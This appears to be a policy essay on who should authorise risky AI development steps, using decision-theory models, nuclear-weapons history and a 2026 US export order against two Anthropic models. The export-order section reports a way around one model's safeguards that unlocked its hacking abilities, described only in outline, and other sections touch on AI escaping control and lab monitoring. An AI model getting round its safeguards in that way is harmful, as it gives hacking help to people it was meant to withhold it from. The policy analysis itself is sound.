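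Many AI decisions are a choice between going ahead and waiting, which favours asking for advice over delegating. Garfagnini and colleagues study a principal who must accept or reject a project. If she knows nothing herself and her adviser's bias is small, asking for advice and delegating have the same result, because she does whatever he recommends. If his bias is large, she is better off keeping the decision. If she also has evidence of her own, asking for his recommendation works better than delegating doubtful cases to him or requiring that they both approve.

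Requiring both parties to approve a project makes a biased adviser less careful. His approval takes effect only if the other party also approves, so he can approve weaker projects and count on her to reject the bad ones. A lab that knows a regulator will check its work might relax its own standards for the same reason. However, both parties in this model have evidence about the same question, whether the project is good, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a lab that knows about danger and an agency that knows about rivals.

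Theorists also disagree about vetoes. Dessein finds that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The veto gives the informed party a reason to propose what the principal will accept rather than what the evidence supports. But Garfagnini and colleagues cite work by Marino in which a veto helps even when the conflict is small, because it deters poor proposals. They also cite work by Mylovanov in which a veto produces the best possible result if the principal carefully chooses what happens after it is used. In AI development, a veto could lead to a full stop, a slower pace or a fixed delay, and the choice among them may matter as much as the veto itself.

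### One key or two

Under a two-key rule, a step goes ahead only if both parties approve. The four-cell payoff example shows when the rule works. One payoff is different in the second column of figures, where advancing with a high risk and a close rival gains 3 instead of losing 4.

| Who decides | Original payoffs | One payoff changed |
|---|---|---|
| The lab alone | 2 | 2 |
| The agency alone | 1.5 | 3.25 |
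| Either can go ahead alone | 1 | 2.75 |
| Two-key rule | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both pool their evidence | 2.5 | 3.25 |

With the original payoffs, the step is worth taking only if the risk is low and the rival is close. The two-key rule allows it in exactly that case, so it does as well as pooling information without either side revealing a secret. Letting either party go ahead alone is the worst option, as in the unilateralist's curse.

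With the changed payoff, a close rival makes the step worthwhile even if the risk is high. The lab doesn't know how close the rival is, so it refuses whenever the risk is high, even when the step is worth taking. The two-key rule still yields 2.5, which is less than if the agency decided alone or if either party could go ahead without the other.

These figures assume each side looks only at its own evidence. A more sophisticated lab would notice that its approval matters only if the agency has also approved, which means the rival is close. It would then approve at high risk too, and the rule would yield 3.25. This reasoning requires the lab to know how the agency decides and to trust its judgement. The same reasoning also makes a biased adviser careless, so it helps only if the lab's interests are close to the public's.

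*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, by Sah and Stiglitz (1985), gives a test for when a second approval is worth requiring. Two reviewers judge each project as good or bad and can't explain their reasons to each other. Suppose each approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If one approval is enough, 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones go ahead. If both must approve, 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones go ahead.

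Requiring one approval and requiring two lead to different decisions only when the reviewers disagree, which happens for about 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, the disputed ones are more often bad, so requiring two approvals is better unless a good project gains at least 1.3 times what a bad one loses.

A step that could cause a catastrophe would usually fail this test. It may pass if refusing it would let a more dangerous rival win, because the gain from a good step is then very large too. Sah and Stiglitz add that each further level of approval takes time, which their basic model leaves out. In an AI race, that delay reduces a developer's lead over its rivals.

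### The right to be wrong

This report has so far assumed that whoever would make the best choices should decide, but democracies often give decisions to people who know less than their advisers. Political scientist Peter Feaver is known for the idea that elected leaders have a right to be wrong about war. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil-Military Relations for National Security* quotes the claim that "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge".

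Feaver applied the principle to a decision he disliked. In 2011 President Obama announced that American troops would start leaving Afghanistan, on a faster schedule than the generals thought wise. In *President's Wrong Is His Right*, Feaver (2011) called the plan extraordinarily risky and suspected that the coming election explained its timing. But he thought Obama was within his rights. The military's job was to say how risky the plan was, and the president's was to weigh that risk against others, accept it, and impose it on the soldiers. If the president was wrong, it was up to the voters to respond.

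Applied to AI, this argument gives the lab the general's role. The lab advises on how dangerous a step is, and an elected leader decides whether to accept the danger. An intelligence agency is also an adviser, and its knowledge of rivals gives it no more right to decide than the lab has. The argument therefore supports leaving the decision to politicians rather than to either of the parties who hold the evidence.

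The strongest reason for this is that part of the decision isn't technical. In the cost formula, L, the loss from a rival's safe success, depends on how many lives someone would risk to avoid living under that rival's influence. Engineers and intelligence officers have no special authority on that question.

A second reason is that the people exposed to the danger didn't choose the lab. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* (Bester, 2005) treats authority as a right to make decisions that affect others, and finds that the party with the most at stake should have control if nobody has private information. For a catastrophic risk, that party is the public. In the model in *The optimal allocation of decision and exit rights in organizations*, the informed party should always decide as long as the uninformed party can leave. That solution isn't available here, because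 nobody can opt out of the effects of an out-of-control AI system the way a customer can stop using a chatbot.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 brought the same principle into public debate. Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses of its models, including autonomous weapons. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that the government rather than companies should have the final say on how the technology is used. Wildeford, who criticizes the Pentagon's conduct in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, accepts this in part, noting that Raytheon doesn't tell the Pentagon which targets to hit with its missiles. Small Wars Journal objects that a single company, its board and its founder's conscience can end up setting the rules for war.

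Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* offers a simpler reading, in which companies decide what they will sell and the government can buy elsewhere. This suggests a distinction between refusing a step in development and taking it. A lab that refuses may frustrate the government, but it exposes nobody to a new danger from its own model, while a lab that goes ahead may put everyone at risk. The argument from consent is therefore much stronger against letting a lab decide to go ahead than against letting it refuse. A government that forced a reluctant lab to continue would need a further argument, probably that a rival's victory would be worse.

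The public may not accept that politicians have a right to be wrong, even in war. *No Right to Be Wrong* reports that Americans are extremely deferential to the military's judgement about when to use force. In June 2019, when Donald Trump was president, Republicans were less deferential than Democrats, who wanted officers to restrain a president they disliked. Public support for letting politicians overrule AI labs could also depend on who is president. Feaver's claim is about who ought to decide, so these findings don't refute it, but voters could be unwilling to hold a president responsible for a decision they thought belonged to the experts.

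### Objections to giving officials the decision

Officials have biases too. In the opening example, the agency's bias was only 0.1. If it were above about 0.26, the lab should decide even if the agency's uncertainty about the danger were halved. Officials whose careers depend on beating China might well have a bias that large. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead could reflect a considered judgement about L or a bias towards rivalry, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Elections add another bias, as Feaver suspected in Obama's case. They can also correct a bias, but only if voters get the chance to respond, which they might not after a catastrophe.

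The argument from consent is also limited to the United States. A president who accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe imposes it on billions of people who have no vote there and whose governments chose neither the president nor OpenAI.

Some critics worry more about power than about errors. If one government controls the most capable AI, the officials in charge may soon no longer need the consent of soldiers, civil servants or taxpayers. Labs pose a similar danger, but a government already has an army and a police force. Dessein and Holden (2021) identify a milder version of the problem in ordinary organisations. When people enjoy being the one who decides, uninformed superiors keep decisions they should delegate, and the problem is especially severe at the top.

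Government is also slow, so whoever sets the default for when officials haven't acted holds part of the decision. If a lab needs permission before it acts, a two-month delay works as a two-month ban. If it can go ahead unless officials object by a deadline, the same delay works as approval. Requiring several agencies to agree makes permission hard to get under the first system and an objection hard to raise under the second.

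### Proposals

The smallest change would leave the decision with labs and give them better intelligence about rivals. The investor Marc Andreessen defended much of this position in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that companies should be free to build AI as fast and aggressively as they can, and that governments should work with them to stay ahead of China and defend against misuse. Such a partnership would presumably include briefings, though he does not focus on them.

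Under the opening rule, a perfect briefing would cut the lab's loss from 0.17 to 0.09, below the 0.11 for a half-informed agency. If the briefing removed less than three-quarters of the lab's uncertainty about rivals, the lab's loss would stay above the agency's. Briefing the lab is quick and keeps the decision close to the technical evidence. But it doesn't address consent or the lab's bias, and it can make the lab less careful if the lab learns that a rival is close.

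Licensing would require a lab to get a government's permission for the most dangerous steps. Sam Altman proposed this to the US Senate in May 2023, asking for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Licensing addresses the objection about consent, and it can also work as a limit, leaving labs free below a set level of capability. Altman's later position reflects the worry about slowness. If the agency can't judge applications for itself, the labs will keep most of the real authority even though the agency has formal authority.

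A joint body could include people from both sides. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, makes a related proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify labs that chose to take part, and certified labs would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. These bodies would set and check standards rather than vote on each step, but they could hire better technical staff than a government office and change their rules faster.

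A joint body that did vote on each step would need members with both security clearances and access to the lab's records. It could then pool evidence and match the best result in either version of the payoff example, which a two-key rule can't always do. The members' biases would still matter, as would the habit of discussing what everyone already knows. In a model by Chakraborty and Yilmaz, summarised by Garfagnini and colleagues, shareholders can choose how biased a company's board is. If they choose well, it no longer matters whether the board or the managers formally decide. For a joint AI body, the power to appoint members could therefore matter more than the voting rule.

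In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a single national project. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, and expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, perhaps by contracting with the labs rather than owning them. In his view, a government project would have a proper chain of command and much better protection against Chinese spies.

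A single national project would bring technical knowledge of the risks and intelligence about rivals into one organization. It would also end the race between American labs, which is closer than the race with China. But it could shut out many of the foreign-born researchers who understand the models best. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) says the effects on racing and security could go either way, and opposes a single project mainly because it would concentrate so much power. The leaders of a project founded to beat China would also find it hard to conclude that they should stop.

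International control would go further and try to remove the rival from the calculation. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that a single institution, supported by its member states, be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI, with its members enforcing a ban on everyone else. If the ban held, q in the cost formula would be close to zero, and waiting would be worthwhile whenever safety work reduced the risk by more than the value of the delayed benefits. People outside the United States would also have some say through their governments.

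Members would still need intelligence about rivals, in this case to check that nobody was breaking the ban with a secret project, and they would have to share that evidence with states they spy on. They would also need a voting rule. Giving every member a veto would block many good steps, as in the unilateralist's curse, but a great power may refuse to join a body that can outvote it.

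## Three decisions made with partial knowledge

Between 1942 and 1950, American leaders twice chose to build a new kind of nuclear weapon without knowing how far their rival had got. Historians can now compare what those leaders believed with what was true. In June 2026 the US government decided who could use two finished AI models, and much of the evidence behind that decision is still secret.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

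In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested to a small group of colleagues in Berkeley, California, that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought this very unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, still took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. They agreed that they needed experiments to be sure.

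The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been above about three in a million. By her account, the calculations came out slightly lower. Compton himself wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

Taken literally, Compton's limit reflects his values as much as physics. Suppose he was certain that Germany would win the war with an atomic bomb if the United States stopped. Accepting a risk of up to three in a million would mean he thought a Nazi victory was three-millionths as bad as the end of humanity. In the cost formula, L, the loss from coming second, would then be 0.000003. If he thought a German bomb was only 10% likely, L would be 0.00003. Compton probably never did this calculation, but the L his limit implies is far smaller than the value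 near 1 implied by Scott Bessent's remark about China.

The best-known calculation of the danger is in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption. The losses always exceeded the gains, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the highest temperatures. By the report's figures, heating enough air to such a temperature would have required completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of material. The first atomic test, in July 1945, fissioned about one kilogram.

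LA-602 gives no probability like the one Buck reported. It is dated August 1946, so the people who approved the first test must have relied on earlier work such as Bethe's. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and LA-602 recommended more research. Wiescher and Langanke describe how physicists at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the early 1950s and found fusion even less likely than assumed in LA-602. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered.

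The physicists judged the danger correctly without help from spies. They could work out an upper limit on the risk because they understood the forces between nuclei and could assume the worst about everything they didn't know. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a more capable model will do, so they can't yet use this method.

The physicists also mostly kept the question to themselves. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he knew of no evidence that they had raised it with American political leaders. Hitler did hear of a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into "a glowing star". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire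 with a Nuclear Weapon* attributes Germany's retreat from building a bomb mainly to practical problems, so this fear probably wasn't decisive.

### The race against a German bomb

German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and many of their former colleagues in America thought Germany might be two years ahead. But in June 1942, German leaders decided against a crash programme. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. The Americans didn't know this. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the American bomb project that year, assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of its industry. According to the Nuclear Museum, he thought any other assumption would have been "unsound and dangerous".

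Secrecy made that assumption hard to test. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014), military intelligence officers could not watch for signs of a German bomb project because the Americans would not tell them anything about atomic energy. In 1943 the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, therefore gave the bomb project its own intelligence operation. Groves, who ran the American project, now also controlled the evidence about its rival.

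His main source of evidence was the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes the mission's breakthrough in the French city of Strasbourg, which the team entered on 25 November 1944. The German physicists there refused to talk, but their letters and ordinary memos showed that the Germans had not separated a useful amount of uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for a bomb. As late as August they had only recently begun work on a reactor, whereas the Americans had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

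Three weeks later the Americans checked this conclusion by sending Moe Berg, an agent who spoke excellent German, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. After the lecture he talked to Heisenberg on a walk and decided that it was not.

The news reached senior officials quickly, but sometimes with less certainty. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told General Eisenhower's chief of staff that the Allies could take another two years to win if they had to, because there would be no German bomb. Groves was more guarded, and wrote to the army's intelligence chief in March 1945 that the evidence tended to confirm that the Germans were "now behind us". In April his staff found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore in Germany, and only then did he tell Marshall that its capture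 seemed to rule out a German bomb.

Some of the scientists at Los Alamos, including Joseph Rotblat, had joined mainly because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Rotblat had helped start the British project for the same reason. By the end of 1944 he had learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he asked to leave. In the *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that security officers first produced a file accusing him of spying. They soon admitted that the file was worthless, but forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

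Telling everyone might not have changed much, because better intelligence about a rival will not stop a project whose staff have other reasons to finish it. From earlier and later conversations, Rotblat thought most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work. Among those with moral concerns, some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

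The project's leaders had other reasons too. IEER's *Always the Target* cites fragmentary evidence that by May 1943 senior planners expected to use the first bomb against Japanese forces. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should help win the current war sooner and that continued American leadership in atomic weapons would make the country safer. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes how the project's aim gradually changed from deterring a German bomb to striking first with an American one.

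The Alsos mission changed its purpose as well. Goudsmit was so sure it had finished its work that he told his wife he might be home around Christmas. Instead, the mission received more staff and equipment in early 1945. Houghton argues that its main task was now to keep German uranium, laboratories and scientists away from the Soviet Union. Evidence that Germany was far behind did not end the competition, because American officials already saw the Soviet Union as another rival.

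Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb in 1939, told Newsweek in 1947, according to Time, that he would not have acted if he had known the Germans would fail. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter to Roosevelt was a great mistake, but that the German danger had given him some justification.

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), co-written by the global risks researcher Haydn Belfield, argues that the best scientists of their generation raced against a rival that was not racing. The Manhattan Project used 0.4% of America's national income in 1944 and brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. It also gave Soviet spies something to steal, which helped Stalin get his own bomb by 1949. The article warns AI experts against making the same mistake over China,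 but accepts that the American scientists were right to act as they did in 1942, given what they knew.

That concession matters because, by their own estimate of three to four years from mid-1942, the Germans could have had a bomb between mid-1945 and mid-1946. The Americans tested theirs in July 1945. If Hitler had chosen a crash programme and the estimate had been right, the race would have been close. It was reasonable to prepare for a race, even though none took place.

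A better criticism is that the Americans were slow to look. The Alsos mission started about 18 months after the German decision and took another year to find the answer. By then the American factories were built, and the project had purposes that did not depend on Germany. Proof in 1942 that Germany was not trying to build a bomb could have changed far more. An AI lab or government that intends to stop if its rival falls behind should therefore decide what evidence would persuade it before it acquires other reasons to continue.

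### The hydrogen bomb and Truman's question

Four years after the war, American intelligence made the opposite mistake. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, although American experts had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date. Houghton blames a system that collected little information from inside the Soviet Union and often based its estimates on how long the Americans and Germans had taken.

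The shock revived Teller's old plan for a hydrogen bomb, which he called the Super. It would use an atomic explosion to fuse forms of hydrogen and could be hundreds or thousands of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which developed America's nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash programme.

The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October 1949. The members present included the Nobel prizewinners Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, and few people alive understood the physics better. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight advised against a crash programme. They objected to what the weapon would do if it worked, since its power had no natural limit and it would mostly be useful for destroying cities.

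They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members wanted it to commit to never building the bomb, whatever the Soviets did. Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test, and that its existing atomic bombs were enough to retaliate if a country broke the pledge. In the terms used for AI races, this was a proposal to stop if rivals did too, with a way to detect violations.

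The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the bomb, while the Atomic Energy Commission opposed it three to two. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met his secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who still opposed a crash programme. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. According to officials' later accounts, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. His advisers said they could, and he replied that in that case there was no choice.

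The answer was correct. Soviet leaders had ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, and the young physicist Andrei Sakharov was already part of it. But Truman's advisers had little or no direct evidence of this, and inferred it from the general ability the Soviets had just demonstrated with their atomic test. Two days after the meeting, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to the Soviets. His arrest made a Soviet programme seem even more likely.

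Truman's question, "can they do it?", was also too broad to settle the matter. The answer would be yes even if a country were 95% likely to build a hydrogen bomb eventually but only 5% likely to build one within two years. The case for waiting depended on the second figure, on how quickly the United States could respond to a Soviet test, and on how much protection its atomic bombs would give it in the meantime. More questions about timing might have helped, even if the intelligence agencies had only poor answers.

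Truman's technical advice was uncertain as well. Calculations during 1950 showed that Teller's original design was impractical, and he and Stanislaw Ulam did not find a workable two-stage design until early 1951. Truman had therefore approved a crash programme for a weapon that nobody yet knew how to build. In 1954 Oppenheimer testified that the 1951 design was technically so attractive that it would have been hard to argue against. The advisers had based their view of whether to proceed partly on a judgement about feasibility, which changed within 18 months.

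Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that waiting would have done little harm. In his 1976 book *The Advisors*, he imagined that the United States had followed the committee's advice until the Soviets tested a device with some fusion in it. The dates of the real tests show why he thought this was safe.

| Date | Test | Approximate power, in megatons of TNT |
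|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | First American two-stage hydrogen device | 10.4 |
| 16 November 1952 | Large American fission bomb | 0.5 |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet device that combined fission and fusion | 0.4 |
| 22 November 1955 | First Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb | 1.6 |

The Soviet test of August 1953 would have been a clear warning, but its design could not easily be made much more powerful, and the United States could have matched it with a large fission bomb. The actual American programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to its first two-stage test. The same effort, started in August 1953, would have succeeded around May 1956, about six months after the first Soviet two-stage test. York thought the delay might have been shorter, partly because the committee had supported some fusion research all along. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons to an estimated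 200 Soviet ones, so a gap of some months would probably not have left the country defenceless.

In his memoirs, Sakharov argued that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin from building the bomb, and that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This counts heavily against the hope behind Fermi and Rabi's pledge. It only partly weakens York's argument, which already assumes that the Soviets would continue. But if they were certain to continue, waiting would have gained less, mainly a few more years without American hydrogen bombs and perhaps a chance to negotiate after Stalin died in 1953.

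York, writing in 1976, also knew when the Soviets had tested each device, whereas Truman had just seen his experts misjudge the date of a Soviet test by almost four years. If the Soviets had found the two-stage design in 1951, the first warning might have been a test of a finished hydrogen bomb rather than a weaker device. An American programme that started then might also have taken longer than 33 months, because there was no guarantee that someone would have the right idea. York's case shows that waiting would probably have turned out well, but not that Truman should have known this.

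In 1950, though, Truman had options between a crash programme and doing nothing. He could have continued the research, improved the search for Soviet tests, built larger fission bombs and set a date to reconsider. Those steps would have reduced the harm from misjudging the Soviets. A lab that is unsure about a rival can similarly prepare to move quickly without taking the dangerous step itself.

The public had little part in the decision. A senator revealed on television that officials were discussing a much larger bomb, but the advisory committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the issues. Technical advisers who expect such treatment have a reason to keep unwelcome judgements to themselves, so a government that wants to use their knowledge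 has to protect them.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign citizen access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for general use. The rule applied worldwide and covered foreign citizens in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said it could not quickly block only foreign citizens, so it turned both models off for everyone.

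The letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern, according to Anthropic's account in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Officials separately told the company that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which were meant to keep ordinary users from accessing the model's full hacking skills. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another American company had alerted senior officials.

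The letter's two legal grounds were a power to place temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security and an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers that fear plausible, given what the models could reportedly do, but calls a worldwide ban on that basis unprecedented. The Commerce Department had also never treated an AI model itself, rather than its underlying data or code, as something it could control this way. It had previously advised that using software over the internet was not an export.

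Anthropic disagreed about the danger. It said the method unlocked the hacking skills in only one specific kind of case, and that people could probably use it to get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It argued that by that standard nobody could release an advanced model. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a clear legal process based on technical facts.

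Outsiders could not tell who was right, because both sides had a stake in the dispute and neither published enough evidence for others to check its claims. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month, so it had a strong reason to call the flaw minor. The administration had been fighting the company for months over military contracts. Kahn reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. If the company that raised the alarm competed with Anthropic, its warning needed careful checking too.

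Letters of this kind are normally private. Commerce has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Secrecy may do little harm when one exporter has to stop dealing with one customer, but here it left millions of users and every other AI developer guessing what the government considered unsafe. As Just Security points out, the department could have explained the threat and what a company had to do about it.

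In a second letter on 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July. No public evidence shows whether Anthropic fixed the flaw, officials decided it was minor, or the two sides simply reached a deal. A customer with employees in Canada had already sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

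This case only partly fits the usual division of knowledge. A technical flaw triggered the order, yet the government appears to have heard about it from a company rather than from its own tests. The government presumably had a better idea than Anthropic of which foreign services might exploit the flaw, although it published nothing on that. Anthropic knew its safeguards well but could not know what those services were planning. Each side had evidence that the other needed, and the order took effect before they had settled their disagreement about the flaw.

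The dispute was about access to finished models, not their development. Nothing in the public accounts suggests the order required Anthropic to stop training, delete its models or stop its American employees from using them. Foreign staff's loss of access may have slowed some research, but that is very different from a pause. The order therefore offers little guidance on who should control training or internal use, and it addressed a risk of misuse rather than loss of control.

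### New arrangements since June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the executive order behind the government's voluntary review of advanced models before release. The order says it does not create a licensing system, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that one exists in practice. The export order showed what could happen to a company that officials distrusted, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

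The review mainly gives the government technical risk knowledge, though often too late to inform a lab's decision to use a model internally. It does not give the lab a right to see intelligence about its rivals.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official name for AI in general. Clayton's office oversees the American intelligence agencies, so someone with access to secret evidence about foreign programmes will be close to the president's decisions on AI. His appointment doesn't by itself give the task force knowledge of how a model might escape control, which would have to come from testers, companies or outside experts.

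The task force also helps get more information out of companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

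Good auditors could supply evidence that short tests miss. They might check whether a lab monitors its models properly, investigates incidents and follows its own safety rules during internal use. However, the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor may also hesitate to criticise a lab that chooses and pays it, unless the standards protect the auditor's independence and let it report serious problems to the government.

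| Arrangement | Knowledge it mainly adds | Who receives it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | What a finished model can do, especially in hacking | Government testers and officials | It may come after months of internal use |
| Task force under the intelligence director | How close foreign rivals are | The president and senior officials | It has no publicly known duty to share this with labs |
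| Outside auditors | How well a lab controls its models | The lab, and perhaps the government | The standards come after the auditors, and companies take part voluntarily |

Together these arrangements could bring more of both kinds of knowledge into government. None of them, as publicly described, requires anyone to combine that knowledge before a lab trains a more capable model or starts using one internally. Truman at least had to hear from Lilienthal, who disagreed with him, before he decided on the hydrogen bomb, but no comparable meeting is required before a lab begins a large training run.

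### The limits of three cases

Three cases can disprove a general rule but are too few to show how often something happens. Groves controlled both the American bomb project and the intelligence about its German rival, and the project continued after that rival turned out to be far behind. So giving the same people both kinds of knowledge doesn't guarantee that a project will stop when its original reason disappears. The case doesn't show that a joint body for AI would usually behave this way, especially if its leaders weren't also responsible for delivering the project.

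The cases don't show a simple way to correct intelligence about rivals either. The Americans overestimated Germany's progress, underestimated the Soviet atomic programme, and then overestimated Soviet missiles. Always assuming that a rival is further behind than it looks would have been right about Germany but wrong about the Soviet atomic bomb.

All three decisions were also American, and they are unusually well known because they were dramatic or controversial. In both nuclear cases the government went ahead, so we can't compare the results with those of a similar government that waited. Nuclear weapons are also an imperfect guide to AI, because their builders intended them to cause enormous destruction when someone chose to use them, while much of the worry about AI concerns harm that its developers neither want nor expect. The fear of igniting the atmosphere is closer to that worry, but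 it was a single question that physicists could answer with a calculation.

No one can yet judge whether the June 2026 order was a mistake, because it is too recent and too much about it is secret. The German papers in Strasbourg settled the argument about Hitler's bomb within days, but York needed 25 years and the dates of Soviet tests to make his case about the hydrogen bomb. Judging the order fairly would require at least the details of the flaw, the intelligence about who might have used it, and the reasons for lifting the controls.
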